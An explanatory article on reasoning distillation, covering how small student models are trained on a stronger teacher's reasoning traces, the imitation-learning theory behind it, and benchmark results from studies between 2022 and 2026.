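# Training small language models on the reasoning traces of stronger models: what they gain, what they miss, and whether they can check it

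## How a student model is trained on a teacher's reasoning traces

A language model produces text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the next one. From about 2022, researchers found that large models solve more problems in mathematics, science and programming when they write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering. In recent models, a trace can be many thousands of tokens long and include false starts, checks and changes of approach.

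The models that write the best traces tend to be large and expensive to run. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Reasoning distillation transfers some of that performance to a smaller model. A stronger model, the teacher, writes traces for a large set of problems, and a smaller model, the student, is trained further to reproduce them. DeepSeek made six students this way, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. By July 2026, TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026) counted the method among the most common in frontier AI.

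Researchers disagree about what the student learns from the teacher's traces. By learning to reproduce worked solutions, it may learn to solve problems, to write text that looks like problem-solving, or some mixture of the two. The training procedure is consistent with all three outcomes.

### Problems and traces

The developer starts with problems whose answers a program can check, usually by comparing a number or expression with a known answer for mathematics and by running tests for code. DeepSeek's training set held about 805,000 samples, of which 395,000 were mathematics and 211,000 were code. Science and logic made up roughly 10,000 each, and most of the rest was general material such as writing and factual questions. Mathematics samples averaged 6,094 tokens. The company said generating the set cost about $10,000 in rented computing.

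The teacher then attempts each problem, often several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, so that the attempts differ. In early work, researchers had to prompt the teacher to write out its steps. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, added "Let's think step by step" to each question. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, showed the teacher eight worked examples and also told it the correct answer before it wrote its steps. With that hint the teacher, Google's PaLM, reached the right answer on 79% of a set of school problems, compared with 60% without it. In a sample of traces that the researchers compared, most of the benefit came from repairs to a missing or wrong step, rather than from copying the answer onto the end of the same faulty steps.

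Reasoning models such as R1 write long traces without being asked to. One of DeepSeek's published training examples concerns *n* positive numbers *a*ₖ that add up to 17. *S*ₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2*k* − 1)² + *a*ₖ²) for *k* from 1 to *n*, and the task is to find the *n* that makes *S*ₙ a whole number. The trace begins by treating each square root as the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle, so that the sum is the length of a path from (0, 0) to (17, *n*²). The shortest such path is a straight line, which immediately gives *S*ₙ = √(*n*⁴ + 289). But the trace doesn't use this shortcut, and reaches the same formula through a long stretch of calculus. It continues, "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps", followed by a list that mostly restates the steps and approves them. After the trace reaches its first candidate answer, *n* = 12, it checks the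 result by calculating that 12⁴ + 289 = 21,025 and confirming that this is 145². A student trained on this example is trained to imitate both kinds of check.

### Filtering by the final answer

Teacher models make mistakes, so the developer compares the last line of each trace with the known answer and discards the traces that disagree. Magister and colleagues reduced 6,725 examples to 5,337 this way. DeepSeek sampled several responses per problem and kept only the correct ones, using another of its models as a judge when a simple rule could not determine whether a response was correct. It also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This filtering verifies each trace's final answer but not the reasoning that led to it.

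A trace can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists flaws such as random guessing, skipped steps, errors in logic or arithmetic, and misused definitions or theorems. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) adds checking a few specific cases and treating them as a general proof. When a maths problem has a single numerical answer, this shortcut can pass the filter every time.

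Ho and colleagues checked the teacher's traces on Date Understanding, a multiple-choice set of calendar questions, by hand and found that 28% of those with a correct answer had faulty or misleading steps. The figure comes from 170 traces on questions where a random guess is right about one time in six, so it is not a good estimate for competition mathematics, where lucky correct answers are much rarer.

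They then trained students on different versions of the set. A student with 6.7 billion parameters scored 55% after training on the 123 traces that passed inspection, and 50% after training on 123 traces drawn at random from the answer-filtered set, so sound steps did help. But it scored 60% after training on all 170 traces, including the faulty ones. This gave developers choosing between cleaner data and more data a reason to leave the steps unchecked.

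Another reason is that grading individual steps is laborious and hard to automate. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared outcome supervision, which gives feedback on the final result, with process supervision, which gives feedback on each step. Process supervision did clearly better, but it took 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. DeepSeek tried automated step-grading while developing R1 but decided against using it in large-scale training, partly because it is hard to define a single step and harder to get a model to grade steps reliably.

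### The loss

The student now trains on the surviving traces by supervised fine-tuning. It sees the problem, and at every position in the teacher's text it must predict the next token. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, write out the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Averaged over the tokens of one example it is

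$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where *x* is the problem, *y*₁ to *y*_T are the tokens of the teacher's trace and answer, and *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The logarithm is the natural one. A token that the student thought certain costs nothing, and the cost climbs steeply as the probability falls towards zero.

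If the student gives three tokens of teacher text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, their losses are 0.105, 0.693 and 4.605, with a mean of 1.80. The third token supplies 85% of the total. It also has the largest gradient on its score (logit), because the size of that gradient is proportional to one minus the token's probability, which is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 for these three.

The third token might be "Wait", which the student would hardly ever have written in the middle of a calculation, or "289", the square of 17, which the student had failed to compute. In both cases, the token's loss is 4.605, and raising its probability to 0.5 lowers the mean loss from 1.80 to 0.50. The formula does not distinguish tokens that carry the reasoning from tokens that carry only its style, so a student can lower its loss considerably by learning the style.

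The student can still learn to calculate, because it has to predict numbers like "289" across hundreds of thousands of different problems and can't always recall them from memory. But the loss gives no extra credit for calculating, and no extra weight to the answer, which may take up two or three tokens in a trace of 6,000.

Part of R1's style was a product decision. Before R1's main training, DeepSeek had annotators rewrite an earlier model's traces in a conversational first person, because users found that more engaging, and then had a language model rewrite more in the same style. As a result, R1's traces use "I" more often. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that these vivid patterns mainly reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not show human-like intelligence. A student trained to copy R1's traces learns this style too, and its training gives the stylistic tokens the same weight as the algebra.

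During training, the student always continues the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any errors. Because the filter removes failed attempts, the training data contains no finished solutions marked as wrong. The only corrected errors in it are those the teacher caught while working through a problem.

DeepSeek used otherwise ordinary settings, training its students for two or three passes over the data with traces of up to 32,768 tokens. It added no reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct attempts. Each student began as an existing open model, called its base model. The two smallest began as versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that already specialised in mathematics, which makes it harder to tell how much of their skill came from the traces.

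### Copying text and matching probabilities

The word "distillation" used to mean, more narrowly, training a student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each position. If the teacher gives 0.6 to "So" and 0.3 to "Wait", the student is trained on both probabilities. A written trace contains only the token the teacher produced. If that was "So", training on the trace lowers the probability of "Wait" along with every other alternative. Ho and colleagues therefore described their method as a distant variant of knowledge distillation, and Sebastian Raschka's newsletter Ahead of AI noted that R1's students are not distilled in the traditional sense.

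The gap is smaller when there are many traces. Over many random samples from the teacher, "So" and "Wait" appear about as often as the teacher's probabilities predict, and the student minimises its average loss by reproducing those proportions. Filtering changes the target slightly, to the teacher's distribution over successful attempts. With only one trace per problem, however, the student sees very little of what the teacher might have written.

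*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (Silvestri and Cetin, 2026) describes standard pipelines as using either fine-tuning or distribution matching. Its own method matches distributions by minimising the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between teacher and student on the answer tokens. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, also depends on the teacher's probabilities.

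Training on the teacher's text is popular because it requires only access to that text, and the two models can split text into tokens differently. But the reasoning trace has to be visible. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, hid its steps, as the DeepLearning.AI article *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* points out, while R1 showed them in full.

### From short rationales to long traces

The method predates R1 by more than two years, but the early reasoning traces were much shorter. A typical rationale from 2022, for a question about tennis balls, had two steps: two cans of three balls make six, and adding the five already there makes eleven. Ho and colleagues at first capped their rationales at 128 tokens. When they raised the limit, they found that rationales longer than about 500 tokens were mostly repetitive or irrelevant.

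Results were mixed even then. Training on the teacher's reasoning raised the score of their largest student, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, from 5% to 33% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. Training on only the answers to the same problems raised it to 15%, while training on 64 different rationales for each problem raised it to 53%. On commonsense questions, though, answer-only training scored higher, 76% to 57%. On GSM8K, a harder set of school math problems, the student scored under 7%, and the researchers judged that even its correct answers were usually luck.

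Magister and colleagues had more success on GSM8K with an 11-billion-parameter student, which scored 8% after answer-only training and 22% after training with rationales. The second score rose to 38% when a calculator redid the student's arithmetic. In many of its failures, then, the student had set the problem up correctly and only got the arithmetic wrong, which is some evidence that it had learned more than phrasing. Results on a simpler task suggested otherwise. After training on joining the last letters of two words, the student scored zero on both three and four words, with or without written steps.

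*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a student on two tasks, giving the answer and giving the rationale, with a tag on the input to show which was wanted. The total loss was the answer loss plus a weighted rationale loss. At test time the student gave only the answer, so any gain had to come from how training on rationales had changed the student, rather than from writing out steps before answering. The rationales did help, and on one benchmark a 770-million-parameter student trained on 80% of the available data beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. However, the student was trained specifically for that task, while PaLM had seen only a few examples in its prompt.

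R1 changed the traces that students train on more than it changed the training method. DeepSeek had trained a predecessor, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and a fixed layout, with no example traces to copy. During that training, its responses grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Since then, students have mostly trained on traces of this kind, edited to be easier to read. Scores also rose sharply. R1's 7-billion-parameter student solved 93% of a set of competition problems much harder than any in the 2022 experiments, but it started from a far better base model than Ho and colleagues had.

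### Benchmarks and measures

The last step is to test the student on problems it has not seen. Ho and colleagues noticed that many of their questions shared a template, with only names and numbers changed, so a random split put near-copies of the training questions into the test. When they put all questions from the same template on the same side of the split, their largest student's score fell from 34% to 21% on MultiArith and from 60% to 49% on Date Understanding. Both lower scores were still well above chance, so template matching explained only part of the student's apparent skill.

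Five benchmarks recur in the later studies:

- **GSM8K** comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and consists of about 8,500 grade-school word problems.
- **MATH-500** is a set of 500 competition problems, the representative subset that Lightman and colleagues drew from a larger collection called MATH. R1 itself scored 97%, so it no longer separates strong models.
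- **AIME** is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students with thirty problems a year and whole-number answers from 0 to 999. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little.
- **GPQA-Diamond** has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it keeps only questions that two experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. Guessing earns 25%.
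- **LiveCodeBench** collects programming-contest problems and keeps adding new ones, an approach that *LiveCodeBench* (2024) adopted so that models could face problems published after their training.

New test problems matter because old ones leak into training data. DeepSeek deleted any training text that shared a run of ten words or word-pieces with a test question, but acknowledged that this does not catch paraphrases. It thought benchmarks from before 2024 might be affected by such leaks.

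The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Since attempts vary, careful evaluators average over many; DeepSeek used 64 per problem for AIME and GPQA-Diamond. Pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate it. For each problem, draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and compute the chance that a random group of *k* contains at least one of them:

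$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The benchmark score is the average pass@k over all problems. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 attempts succeed, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is just under 0.95.

Comparing pass@1 with pass@64 can show how training improved a student. R1 had a pass@1 of 79.8% on AIME 2024 and a pass@64 of 90.0%, so it could solve some problems that it often failed. If training raises a student's pass@1 but not its pass@64, the student has become more reliable on problems that its base model could already solve occasionally. A rise in both is better evidence of capability transfer, meaning a gain on new problems that format, length and memorised answers cannot explain. Multiple-choice tests are poorly suited to detecting such transfer, because random guessing on GPQA-Diamond would give a pass@10 of about 94%.

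All of these scores help show whether the student solves more problems than before, but they reveal little about what it copied from the teacher to do so. A final answer does not show whether the student needed the calculations in the traces or would have improved as much from their length and layout. To find out, researchers have to alter the traces or examine what the student writes and computes. They also need a separate test of whether the student can judge its own work, which measures how well it tells its correct solutions from its wrong ones. A student could write "let me check" wherever its teacher would have, approve whatever it found, and still have a low loss and a good pass@1.

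## What learning theory predicts about copied reasoning

Training a program to copy an expert one decision at a time predates language models, and in robotics it is called behaviour cloning. For instance, researchers record a human driver and train a program to predict each turn of the wheel from what the driver saw. The program learns only from situations that the driver's own steering led to, so once it drifts towards the verge, it encounters views that are not in the recordings. A student model has the same problem when it makes an error such as 17² = 279 and must then continue from a line that its teacher would almost never have written.

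Theorists have worked out how much harm this mismatch can do and when it does none. Much depends on whether the student can copy the teacher exactly. If it could, it would not need to judge its own work separately, because it would reproduce the teacher's checks too. Otherwise it makes errors of its own, and its success depends partly on whether it detects them.

### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert on an average fraction ε of the steps along the expert's own path. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

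$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where *J* is the expected total cost. Over *T* steps, the learner departs from the expert's choices *T*ε times on average. After a departure it may be somewhere the demonstrations never covered, where nothing limits its error rate, so one departure can spoil up to *T* steps. Multiplying the two gives *T*²ε.

Some problems come close to this worst case. Ross and colleagues cite one that Kääriäinen described in 2006, in which a learner predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs. Its mistakes follow the same formula as a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which an error inverts everything after it until another error reverses the effect. A learner that makes 1 error in 1,000 outputs when working from correct text makes about 284 on average when working from its own outputs.

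The bound is lower for a maths solution, because only the final answer counts. The total loss is then at most 1, and the same argument limits the extra failure rate to about *T*ε, which grows with the solution's length rather than with its square.

The extra loss also grows more slowly when the learner can recover from mistakes. Ross and colleagues showed that if one mistake adds at most *u* to the total loss once the expert takes over, the extra loss is at most *uT*ε. But here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, which can't be measured from recordings of the expert. Their algorithm, DAgger, therefore lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation, and adds the answers to the training data. On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models.

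### When copying avoids the growth

The 2010 bound takes ε as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) finds that when the learner trains on the log-loss, as student models do, the error's dependence on length can disappear.

The argument is simplest for a teacher that always makes the same choice in the same situation. The log-loss summed over a trace is the negative log-probability of the whole trace, so training fits whole traces and not only isolated steps. Student and teacher write identical text until the first token at which they differ, so the chance that they ever differ is the same whichever of them is writing. If training makes the student unlikely to differ from the teacher anywhere in the teacher's traces, the student is equally unlikely to do so in its own, and errors have little chance to compound.

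With *n* training traces, the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. *R* is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of different students that training could produce. The length of the trace does not appear. This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's bound, because ε no longer stays fixed: a 1% chance of any departure in 1,000 steps means an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step, and the theorem implies that enough traces will achieve it.

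The result holds under conditions that a small student only partly meets. The total reward must stay bounded as traces get longer, which is true when only the final answer counts. The same parameters must choose every token, which is true of transformers, the standard design for language models. Some setting of the student's parameters must also make it behave exactly like the teacher, an assumption called realizability. This is doubtful when R1 is more than 400 times the size of its smallest student. The student only has to match R1 on the kinds of problem it will face, but R1 does a great deal of computation inside its layers to choose each token, and a smaller network may be unable to reach the same choice.

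The theorem is informative about how error changes with length, but even with realizability it gives no useful bound on the size of a real student's error. R1's smallest student has 1.5 billion parameters, so at 16 bits each its log|Π| is about 17 billion. With 805,000 samples, the formula's bound on the error is above 100,000, though the error can't exceed 1.

Reasoning models choose tokens partly at random. For such teachers, Foster and colleagues proved that the shortfall generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many traces. Filtering by final answer should help, because the term that shrinks this slowly depends on how much the teacher's reward varies, and the filtered traces all receive full reward. But the student must then represent a version of the teacher that always answers correctly, which may be harder than representing the real one.

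Foster and colleagues tested their theory with imitators built on the same architecture as their experts, so an exact copy was possible. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not noticeably increase the shortfall. The shortfall grew with length in a language task, where a small transformer had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the longer task needing a more complex expert, and the expert's weights also grew with length, which is consistent with that explanation. Long reasoning traces are probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, because harder problems tend to need longer solutions.

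### Errors that the student repairs

Suppose a student model makes an error on 1 step in 1,000, the errors are independent, and any uncorrected error makes the answer wrong. If the model corrects none of its errors, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, of its 1,000-step traces reach the right answer. If it corrects half of its errors, only 1 step in 2,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the share rises to 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 61%. For 5,000-step traces, correcting half of the errors raises the share from 0.7% to 8%.

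A trace with a false start shows the student what a wrong approach looks like, how the teacher abandons it, and where the teacher resumes. Clean solutions can't demonstrate how to recover from errors because they contain none.

Wei and Kim (2026) proved in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* that this can make a very large difference in a toy model of reasoning. A solver walks through a graph from a starting point to a fork with *W* branches. Each branch runs through *K* pairs of nodes, with *L* parallel edges joining each pair, and ends in a leaf. One of the leaves is the target.

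The untrained model moves at random. Training on shortest paths teaches it to keep moving forward, but those paths never turn back, so it still moves at random when leaving a dead end. At each pair, *L* edges lead back towards the dead end and one leads out, and after a wrong choice the model goes forward to the dead end again. To escape, it has to choose correctly about *K* times in a row, so its expected search time grows in proportion to *W* × *L*ᴷ. A model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for length, learns to retreat directly and takes time proportional to *W* × *K*. With *W* = 3 branches, *K* = 3 pairs and *L* = 5 parallel edges, *W* × *L*ᴷ is 375 and *W* × *K* is 9.

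Wei and Kim also proved that supervised training on the second model's traces gives a new student the same fast search. A student can therefore learn recovery by copying if the traces contain it.

In this graph, though, the solver needs no skill to notice an error. A leaf has only one edge, so a solver at the wrong leaf has to turn back, and a verifier stops the search at the right leaf. In algebra, a wrong line can look much like a right one, and nothing forces the student model to go back.

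In the 1,000-step example, checking helps only if the student notices its errors. If it approves every step, it repairs nothing, and 37% of its traces are free of errors, the same as without checking. False alarms can also cancel the benefit. If a student repairs half of its errors but replaces 1 correct step in 2,000 with a wrong one, the figure is again 37%.

*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) offers some evidence that a model learns to write a valid backtracking move more easily than it learns when to backtrack and where to resume. Its experiments trained small language models to find paths in a hidden graph and to solve Sudoku and block-stacking puzzles. On the graph task, models trained only on correct solutions learned the format of a successful path but rarely recovered from mistakes. Models trained on backtracking recovered far more often and solved substantially more problems. The evidence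 that choosing when and where to backtrack is harder comes from the puzzles, where results were more sensitive to the details of training.

Another difficulty is that the teacher's traces show recoveries from the teacher's errors, while a small student makes different ones, including arithmetic slips that R1 would seldom make. The student may learn to catch mistakes it rarely makes and get little practice catching its own.

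### A student too small for its teacher

Foster and colleagues' main guarantee requires that some possible student match the teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where none does, called misspecification, and gives distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example.

Squared Hellinger distance measures how far apart the student's and teacher's probability distributions are. Their success rates differ by at most its square root. If the best possible student is at a squared distance of ε², next-token training can produce one at about ε²*H*, where *H* is the length of the text in tokens. Suppose the best student's squared distance is 0.0001, so its success rate is within 1 percentage point of the teacher's. At 1,000 tokens, and ignoring constant factors, training could miss that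 student and settle on one at a squared distance of 0.1, whose success rate is only guaranteed to be within about 32 points of the teacher's.

Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, some growth of this kind occurs with any method that adds up a separate loss for each token, even if it trains on the student's own attempts. An estimator from statistics avoids this growth but is impractical to compute. Because these results concern the worst case, they show that length can hurt a small student, but not how much it does in practice.

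The log-loss also affects which imperfect copy the student becomes. Training on sampled traces approximates matching the teacher's distribution, as *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) notes. Apart from the weighting of long and short traces, this means minimising the forward KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

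where *P*(*y*) is the probability that the teacher writes trace *y* and *Q*(*y*) is the student's. Reverse KL swaps *P* and *Q*. Both are zero for a perfect copy, but they penalise imperfect copies differently.

A teacher might solve a problem in two steps, using algebra half the time and geometry half the time, and never mixing the two. Suppose the student is too small to take its first step into account when choosing its second. If it always used algebra, it would give geometry a probability of zero, and the forward KL would be infinite. The student that minimises forward KL picks the method for each step at random, so half of its solutions mix the methods. Reverse KL is infinite for any student that mixes the methods, because the teacher never does. The student that minimises reverse KL uses only one method, and its solutions are always valid.

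Training with forward KL makes a small student spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, and over combinations that make no sense. Reverse KL concentrates the probability on part of the teacher's range. A student trained with reverse KL might score higher on pass@1 but have fewer alternative solutions to try over repeated attempts. Computing reverse KL requires text written by the student and the teacher's probabilities for that text, which stored traces don't provide.

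The same reasoning applies to checking. Suppose 2% of a teacher's steps are wrong, and it writes "wait" after 90% of its wrong steps and 1% of its right ones. A student that can't tell right steps from wrong ones gets the lowest loss by writing "wait" at the overall average rate, 2.8%, after every step. Its traces would contain "wait" as often as the teacher's, but regardless of where the errors are. Minimizing reverse KL on the same steps would lower the rate to about 1.1%, but the student still couldn't tell the steps apart.

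### What written steps make learnable

Traces still have their main theoretical advantage, which is that they show the student what to compute between the question and the answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) analyses this advantage. In its model, an unknown rule produces the next token from the text so far. The same rule is applied *T* times, and the last token is the answer. One learner sees all *T* tokens during training, and another sees only the question and the answer.

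The number of examples each learner needs depends on how flexible the possible rules are. For yes-or-no rules, the standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Joshi and colleagues proved that for a fixed VC dimension, learning from answers alone can require a number of examples proportional to the number of steps, *T*. When the learner also sees the steps, the number needed grows at most with the logarithm of *T*. Going from 10 steps to 6,000 could multiply the examples needed by 600 without the steps, and by less than four with them.

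*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removed even the logarithm, showing that with visible steps the number of examples need not depend on *T* at all. With answers alone, the number can grow with *T* at almost any rate between constant and linear. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reached the best possible rate for two-token vocabularies with a simple method. The method trains several models on random resamples of the traces and takes a majority vote on each token. The majority can be right at every step even if no single model is, which is why the number of examples does not depend on the length of the trace.

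The gap in computing time may matter more than the gap in data. Joshi and colleagues considered rules that take a weighted sum of the last *d* bits and write 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. When the steps are visible, a trace of 1,000 steps gives 1,000 one-step examples, each a simple constraint on the weights, and linear programming can efficiently find weights that satisfy them. When only the answer is visible, the learner has to work out 999 hidden bits that depend on the unknown weights. The answers may contain enough information to identify a good rule, but under a widely held assumption, which follows from the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption, no algorithm can find one in polynomial time.

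These theorems give a good reason to expect traces to transfer capability, since a learner that correctly predicts every step on new problems has acquired the procedure. But they again assume that the learner can represent the teacher's rule, and they treat the teacher's output as the only correct one. Hanneke and colleagues note that assuming a single correct output suits yes-or-no questions better than proofs, which can be correct in many ways. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that many partial solutions have several valid continuations, and that trace training pushes the student towards the teacher's choice even where the student's own was better.

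*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) showed that maximising the likelihood of demonstrations can fail when the rule for which answers are correct is simple but the demonstrator's way of choosing among them may not be. In the same setting, a method built around the possible rules for correctness learns to answer almost as well as the demonstrator. A student model may therefore use capacity to copy the teacher's habits when it would benefit more from learning what makes an answer correct.

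### Predictions for experiments

If student models learn procedures from traces, training on traces should improve on answer-only training most for problems where later steps depend on earlier ones, and little for one-step questions. Changing the numbers in a trace, or reordering steps that depend on each other, should hurt performance more than rewording the trace. If the models learn mainly surface form, wrong numbers should do little harm as long as the layout and familiar phrases stay the same.

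The results on misspecification suggest that small students trained on the same traces as large ones should fall further behind as solutions get longer. Some small students may also learn more from a weaker teacher that they can represent than from a stronger one that they can't.

Traces in which the teacher makes a mistake and corrects it should teach a student model more than error-free solutions to the same problems, but only if the student can recognise an error. A direct test is to insert a mistake into the student's reasoning and compare how often it writes "wait" after the mistake and after a correct step. Equal rates would mean that the student had copied how often its teacher writes "wait" without learning to write it in response to errors.

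## Benchmark scores before and after imitation, from 2023 to 2026

Researchers who tested students before and after training seemed to reach opposite conclusions in 2023 and 2025. The 2023 students of ChatGPT learned its style and little else, while some 2025 students of R1 and similar teachers gained more than 40 points on competition mathematics. Both groups learned by predicting the teacher's next token, so the difference must come from the base models, the training text or the tests.

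### Students of ChatGPT

By the spring of 2023, several groups had fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and the developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by training their own imitation models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly from conversations that users had shared online.

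About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers write that this surprised them.

They also ran three benchmarks with fixed answers: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects; HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks; and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. Broad imitation didn't raise any of the scores, even with more training text. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter student fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

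Meanwhile, the students' style became steadily more like the teacher's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training did so 13% of the time, and a student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself also used a list in 83% of cases, so the student had almost nothing left to learn about when to write lists. In one example, ChatGPT and a student both explain how a family of learning algorithms improves on an older algorithm, REINFORCE. Each gives an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's list is mostly right, but the student's is wrong throughout and credits REINFORCE with a component it doesn't have. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell the two answers apart.

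Narrow imitation worked better when Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and trained LLaMA only on those. The larger student's score rose from 20% to 27%, closing 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. The 6,000 pairs could hardly have contained the facts needed for the test, so the student more likely learned to give facts it already had in the short form the test required. The researchers similarly see fine-tuning in general as a light method for drawing out what a model learned in its original training. They concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation, and their larger base models did score higher.

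Microsoft researchers blamed the training text instead. In June 2023, they presented Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student of GPT-4, and argued that earlier imitators had copied style because their data contained little except finished answers. They trained Orca on step-by-step explanations. The 2022 experiments had given mixed support for this idea, since written steps helped with arithmetic but hurt on commonsense questions. Gudibande and colleagues' diagnosis implies a different remedy from the Microsoft researchers', and the student models of 2025 benefited from both remedies.

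### Students of R1

DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives scores for its six students, all trained on the same 804,745 examples. The examples average 5,355 tokens each and total about 4.3 billion, 29 times as many as the largest set in the ChatGPT study. The scores below are percentages. For the voting column, the student answers each problem 64 times and DeepSeek counts only the student's most common answer.

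| Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, voting | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

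The smallest student beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading non-reasoning model of 2024, on both mathematics tests; GPT-4o solved 9.3% of AIME 2024. The student scored much lower than GPT-4o on science questions (33.8% against 49.9%) and programming (16.9% against 32.9%), perhaps because its base model specialised in mathematics.

On AIME, voting nearly removes the effect of size among students with 7 billion parameters or more, but the 1.5-billion student stays far behind. The 7-billion and 32-billion students are 17 points apart in single attempts and level with voting. The 7-billion student evidently produces the right answer to most of these problems more often than any particular wrong one, but less reliably than the 32-billion student does. Size still makes a clear difference on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, but DeepSeek gives no voting scores for them.

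DeepSeek compared its students with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 32-billion-parameter model that it had trained by reinforcement learning alone, but not with the students' own base models, so these figures don't show how much imitation changed the students' scores.

### A thousand examples

Two studies from early 2025 did test the same model before and after training, and they used very little data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a trace for each. They discarded badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then picked 1,000 of the rest, spread across subjects and weighted towards long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500 and from 49.0%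 to 56.6% on GPQA-Diamond.

The choice of questions seems to have mattered a lot. A student trained on 1,000 traces chosen only for variety of subject scored 26.7% on AIME 2024, the same as the base model. Training on all 59,000 traces gave 53.3%, one problem better than training on a different selection of 1,000.

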